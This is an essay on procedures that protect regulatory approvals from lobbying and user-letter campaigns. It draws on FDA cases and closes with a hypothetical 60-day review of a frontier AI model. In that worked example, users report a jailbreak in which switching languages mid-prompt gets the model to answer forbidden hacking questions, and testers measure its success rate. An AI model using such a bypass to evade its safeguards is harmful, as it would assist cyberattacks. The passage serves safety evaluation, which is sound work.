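When American officials withdrew Fable 5 in June, they had no published standard to test it against, and outsiders couldn't tell how much calls from other companies had influenced the decision. An agency can avoid both problems by settling its procedures before a campaign begins. Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether such procedures protect decisions, so most of the evidence comes from cases in which agencies had no such procedures.

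### Before an application arrives

An agency should publish its approval threshold, the tests it will run and the results that count as a pass. Otherwise officials under pressure can lower the standard without admitting it, or even noticing. Drug regulators already expect companies to choose a trial's main measure and method of analysis before it starts. The US health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three: aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025). For aducanumab and eteplirsen, the FDA had used analyses that weren't in the companies' original plans. The inspector general picked ten of the 24 drugs because people had already raised concerns about them, so the sample can't show how common the problem is.

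NICE, the British body that decides which drugs the health service should pay for, publishes the price it will normally accept for an extra year of healthy life. In December 2025 the government agreed to raise that figure as part of a trade deal with the United States. Publishing the figure let everybody see what had changed and argue about it, though it didn't prevent the pressure from working.

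The main drawback of publishing tests is that companies will train their products to pass them. An agency can publish the type of test and the pass mark while keeping the exact questions or routes secret until after the test. It must also be able to add a test when a new danger appears, as long as it gives a technical reason.

Tests also need people to run them. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency had more than 1,000 openings in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before. For frontier models, a staff shortage could decide the outcome. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyzed a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Under it, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but couldn't block them. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so a company could get past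 an understaffed CAISI by waiting, without a campaign. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Fees can provide the money, but an agency that bills by the hour, as the RDW did with Tesla, invites arguments about how much testing is necessary. The FDA instead charges drug companies fees set in advance under federal law. Either way, the agency comes to depend on the industry's money, so funding from general taxation is safer if legislators will provide it.

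Officials also need some protection from dismissal if they refuse to approve a popular product. The US Supreme Court weakened that protection in June 2026, when it ruled that Congress can't restrict the president's power to remove the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The Federal Reserve is a likely exception.

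Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes a rule, issued in February 2026, that lets the president move "policy-influencing" career staff into a category without the usual rights to notice and appeal. Unions have sued. The government had estimated that the rule could affect about 50,000 positions, but it is unclear how many of those belong to safety reviewers. According to OPB's *It's about to get easier for Trump to fire federal workers* (2026), 94% of more than 40,000 public comments opposed the rule, which the administration issued anyway. Secure tenure also protects officials who are slow or bad at their jobs, but an American agency that can't promise secure tenure has to rely more heavily on written records.

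Finally, the agency should require applicants to report any appeal they make to users. The report should give the appeal's wording, its dates, any payments, and how many people saw it and how many responded, so that officials could work out the response rate. Applicants already have these figures, so reporting them would take little work.

### What companies already have to disclose

American federal law requires almost no disclosure of grassroots lobbying, the legal term for getting other people to contact officials. The Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't regulate it. An organization reports such spending only if it chooses to use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes appeals about legislation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops, and Public Affairs Campaigns* (2025). Congress considered requiring disclosure in 2007 but left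 it out of the ethics law it passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Grassroots Lobbying*.

Some states and cities go further. In New York, a sponsor that spends more than $5,000 on letter-writing campaigns or rallies about legislation may have to register and report. California has a $5,000 threshold for groups that do only grassroots work, and Baltimore's is $1,000. Pennsylvania requires appeals to name who paid for them.

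Spending thresholds work for campaigns that buy advertisements and hire callers. A company with an app can send a prompt to millions of users for almost nothing, so the cheapest and fastest kind of campaign may fall below the threshold. Rules written for legislation may also not cover an appeal about one product's approval.

The European Union's Transparency Register counts grassroots initiatives as lobbying. Registered companies report their yearly lobbying costs, but not how many people a particular appeal reached. The register covers lobbying of the Commission, which includes the AI Office, as well as the Parliament and Council. It does not cover lobbying of national bodies such as the RDW, to which Tesla directed owners of its cars. National rules vary. In Ireland, for example, organizations report on the lobbying register whether they ran a grassroots campaign.

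Since October 2025, EU law has also required political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor. The definition includes messages designed to influence a regulatory process, even if a company sends them through its own channels. It is uncertain whether a carmaker's notice to its customers about one approval would count. Even if it did, the label would only identify who was asking owners to write, which Tesla's owners already knew. The regulator still would not know how many owners had ignored the request.

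### While the messages are arriving

Messages from users should go to a separate address or web form, so that they don't take up testers' time. The form should have one space for opinions and another for faults, with questions about what happened, when, and in which version. NHTSA's defect complaint system is similar, and it supplied most of the incidents behind the investigation of Teslas running red lights. Forms put some people off, so the agency should still accept letters.

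Staff who don't assess safety should then summarize the messages, passing on reports of faults in full but leaving out how many people support the product. The EPA already groups identical letters, but agencies don't usually hide the totals from their reviewers. They should do so because reviewers can find it hard to set aside what they have heard. HHS OIG found that the committee members who favored accelerated approval at the eteplirsen hearing largely cited patients' testimony.

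A summary can omit something important, so safety staff should also read a random sample of the messages that weren't forwarded to them. Brookings suggested that language models could help agencies group and summarize comments. An agency that does this while reviewing an AI company's product should not use that company's model.

The agency should also log every contact with the applicant, and every call from a politician or rival about the application. The FDA's file on aducanumab recorded 13 meetings with Biogen, five of them between July 2019 and July 2020. Congressional investigators counted at least 40 in that period. Fortune (2022) reported that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in 12 months, and possibly more, because the FDA had no clear record. Records were missing for other drugs too. Of the 152 meetings the inspector general identified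 across all 24 approvals, 24% had no minutes or summary. The FDA agreed to keep better records, and HHS OIG listed that recommendation as implemented in May 2026.

The US Federal Communications Commission requires anyone who lobbies its officials in person to file a public summary within two business days in most of its open proceedings. Such a log takes time to keep and may make engineers less frank, so an agency could publish the date, participants and subject immediately and the technical details after the decision.

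A random survey of users and non-users can correct the impression that the letters represent the public. It can also measure how much people would benefit from the product, as the FDA's patient survey did for the obesity implant. A good survey takes weeks, so the agency should have the questions and contractor ready in advance.

### After the decision

The agency should publish its reasons, the evidence it relied on and any dissent by staff. This makes it harder for a senior official to overrule reviewers without explaining why. The FDA has released such records in several disputes. According to one memo described by CBS News, political appointees requested narrower terms for Novavax's COVID vaccine after career scientists had concluded that the data supported approving it for everyone aged 12 and older.

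Pressure from above also affected Tzield, a diabetes drug. An FDA memo describes a council of selected officials who voted on issues in applications under a fast-track voucher program. According to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026), the acting head of the drug center repeatedly overruled career staff to block the drug and didn't document her evidence. The public learned this because her successor wrote the memo, so publication should be automatic, with a fixed deadline, and not depend on who takes over.

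If an agency publishes staff memos, staff may write less candidly and angry users may harass dissenters. Leaving out the names of junior staff would reduce both problems. An agency may also have to withhold trade secrets or instructions for misusing a model, but it can usually publish the test scores.

The regulator should also state in its published reasons whether the decision sets a precedent. The campaign for eteplirsen, a Duchenne drug, helped to lower the standard for other drugs. After approving it, the FDA gave accelerated approval to three more Duchenne drugs with similar effects on dystrophin. One reviewer doubted the evidence met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

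If an approval depends on later evidence, each condition needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. In the European Union, a conditional approval for a drug lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it. This is better than leaving officials to start a withdrawal, which took the FDA 30 months with Makena. But each renewal gives the company a chance to campaign again.

### Would this make regulators deaf?

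Critics can fairly object that these measures protect unelected experts from the people who live with their decisions. Experts have their own habits and fears, and may undervalue benefits they don't receive. The Supreme Court's June ruling rests on a related principle. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Federal Trade Commission exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive".

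The objection is right about the approval threshold, which is a judgment about acceptable risk. Elected officials should set or approve the threshold after hearing from users and non-users, and should be able to revise it. The objection is much weaker against the estimate of whether a product is safe, because voters' wishes don't affect how often a car crashes. A minister could still overrule the agency, as long as the minister signs a public statement of the reasons so that voters know whom to hold responsible.

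Insulating reviewers from a campaign could make an agency worse if it shuts out the public but not the applicant. Reviewers would still talk to the company's engineers every week and might come to share their view of the product. The agency therefore needs the contact log and a way for outsiders to report faults.

### Would disclosure restrict free speech?

Writing to the government and asking others to do so are both protected speech in the United States. Disclosure rules can expose unpopular groups to retaliation, and their paperwork can deter small groups. The Supreme Court has taken these dangers seriously. In 1958 it stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list, and in 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state.

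But courts have long allowed some burdens on these rights when a law serves an important enough purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a lobbying disclosure law that it interpreted as covering an "artificially stimulated letter campaign" aimed at Congress.

Requiring applicants to disclose the numbers and wording of their campaigns, but not users' names, can avoid the worst dangers of a disclosure rule. Companies could still run any campaign they like, and users would not have to file anything. The penalty for breaking the rule should be a fine, because refusing a safe product would punish its users for the company's conduct.

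The rule would still be lopsided because it would cover only applicants, not a taxi union or a rival that organized letters against the product. Extending the duty to everyone who organizes a large campaign would be fairer, but it would burden more speech and be harder to defend in court. An agency could start with applicants and ask other organizers to report voluntarily.

### Would slow procedures cost lives?

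If a product would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, each month of unnecessary delay results in about 100 preventable deaths. AIDS activists made this argument about drugs, and regulators cannot answer it by pointing to a careful procedure if that procedure causes the delay. Most of the measures here need not delay the decision, because staff who are not running the tests can sort messages, keep the log and run the survey while testing continues.

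Whether extra testing is worth the delay depends on the evidence so far and how quickly the agency could correct a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good product does 1 unit of good a month and a bad one does 4 units of harm. An agency that is 90% sure the product is good could spend a month on a conclusive test. Waiting loses 0.9 units of benefit on average. Approving at once risks an average of 0.4 units of harm for each month a bad product would stay on sale. The test is therefore worth the wait if a bad product would stay on sale for more than 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, months. If the agency is already 99% sure, that threshold rises to about 25 months.

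The objection is therefore strongest when the evidence is already good and the agency can withdraw a product quickly. An agency should also have a deadline, or it can avoid blame by never deciding. But if approval is automatic once the deadline passes, a company can gain by supplying its data late, so the deadline should be paused while the agency waits for the applicant.

The agency can make waiting less harmful by letting those who would benefit most use a model during the review. Security teams, for example, could use it under supervision, much as some patients get access to drugs still in trials.

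### A 60-day review with 400,000 messages

A hypothetical agency can approve or refuse frontier models. Its published threshold is 80%. To pass one of its required tests, a model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks must fail in no more than 2% of attempts to bypass them.

| Days | Safety staff | Message team | Estimate that the model is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–10** | File a dated test plan and study the company's results | Open the web form and prepare the survey | 70% |
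| **11–30** | Run the planned tests | Sort the messages and pass on reports of faults | 75% |
| **31–45** | Try to reproduce a reported fault and check claims of benefit | Finish the survey | Model fails a required test |
| **46–60** | Test a repaired version and write the decision | Write a public summary of the messages | 82% |

On day 12 the company shows a prompt to 40 million users, and 1% of them (400,000) write in support. Software finds that 372,000 of the messages follow a template. The other 28,000 contain some original text. Twelve people need about 11 working days to read those, at two minutes per message.

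Safety staff read 300 randomly chosen template messages and find nothing new. Up to about 1% of all the template messages, or 3,700, could still contain something useful, so the form has a separate space for faults.

Thirty people who tried an early version report that the model answers forbidden hacking questions if they switch languages halfway through. One report would have been enough to justify a test. Safety staff try this 200 times and succeed 36 times (18%), so the agency can't approve this version, however many people want it.

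Fifteen hospital security teams write that the new model can analyze malicious software that older ones can't. This could be a legitimate reason to change the decision, because it would raise the benefit, *B*. If *B* rose from 1 to 1.5 while the harm stayed at 4, the threshold would fall from 80% to 73%. Staff test models already on sale on the hospitals' 15 samples. Those models handle 12 of them, so staff leave *B* unchanged. If the older models had failed on all 15, the agency could have lowered the threshold, provided it published the reason and applied the new figure to the next company too.

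The survey finds that 62% of users but only 27% of non-users want the model released immediately. The agency publishes this result for legislators to consider when they next review the threshold, but it has no effect on the decision. On day 43, a minister's office calls to ask whether the agency could finish before the company's conference on day 45. Staff log the call, which doesn't affect the decision either.

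The company repairs the fault. Because one missed fault suggests there may be others, staff put the chance that the repaired version is safe enough at 60%. They try 200 new ways around the safeguards, including some in mixed languages, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 2%, all 200 would fail less than 2% of the time. Staff judge this result 90% likely for a model that is safe enough and 30% likely for one that isn't. Out of 1,000 such models, 540 of the 600 safe ones and 120 of the 400 unsafe ones would pass, so the estimate rises to 540 in 660, or 82%.

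The agency approves the model on day 60. It publishes the test results, the contact log and a dissent from a reviewer who put the probability at 70%. The approval expires after a year, and the company must let the agency repeat the tests before each major update. An approval so close to the threshold will look suspicious after 400,000 messages and a minister's call. But anyone can check that the test plan dates from before the campaign and that the agency rejected the version the users had asked for.

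### Signs that pressure has moved a decision

An outsider judging a real decision will rarely have such a complete record. Several signs justify a closer look, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **The agency drops or shortens a test** | The test didn't measure what staff thought | Whether staff wrote down a technical reason before seeing the results |
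| **Leaders overrule staff without written grounds** | They explained their reasons in a meeting | Minutes, and whether the staff agree with that account |
| **The decision coincides with a company's announcement** | The company planned around the agency's date | Which of them set the date first |
| **A leader announces a conclusion before staff finish** | The remaining work was routine | Whether unfinished reviews contained objections |
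| **The agency changes its measure of success** | The original measure proved unreliable | Whether the new measure was in the original plan |
| **The agency doesn't ask its advisers the deciding question** | The question arose after they met | Whether there was time to call them back |

The approval of aducanumab shows the last of these signs, because the FDA never asked its advisory committee to vote on whether the drug's effect on amyloid plaques justified accelerated approval.

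American courts have treated some of these signs as evidence of improper pressure. In 2009 a federal judge sent back the FDA's refusal to make the emergency contraceptive Plan B available without a prescription to women of all ages. The judge noted that senior officials had taken the decision away from the usual staff, gone against an advisory committee and decided before the scientific reviews were complete. Much the same happened with eteplirsen, except that the FDA approved the drug. Courts seldom examine approvals, because a plaintiff has to show that the decision injured them, and someone who doubts a drug can decline to take it.

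Overruling staff can be proper. BioCentury's *FDA regulatory moves reflect a steadying ship* (2026) reported that the FDA approved a treatment in August 2026 after an advisory committee disagreed with the agency's reviewers. An independent committee had considered the evidence, which is much more reassuring than an unexplained order from senior officials.

Since courts are unlikely to step in, an agency needs its own rule for when to get a second opinion. The inspector general advised the FDA to define when its accelerated approval council must examine an application. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026. A simple rule would require a second opinion whenever a senior official overrules both the reviewers and the advisory committee. People who had no part in the original review would then decide the case again from the test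 results and the published threshold, without seeing the campaign's messages or knowing how many there were.
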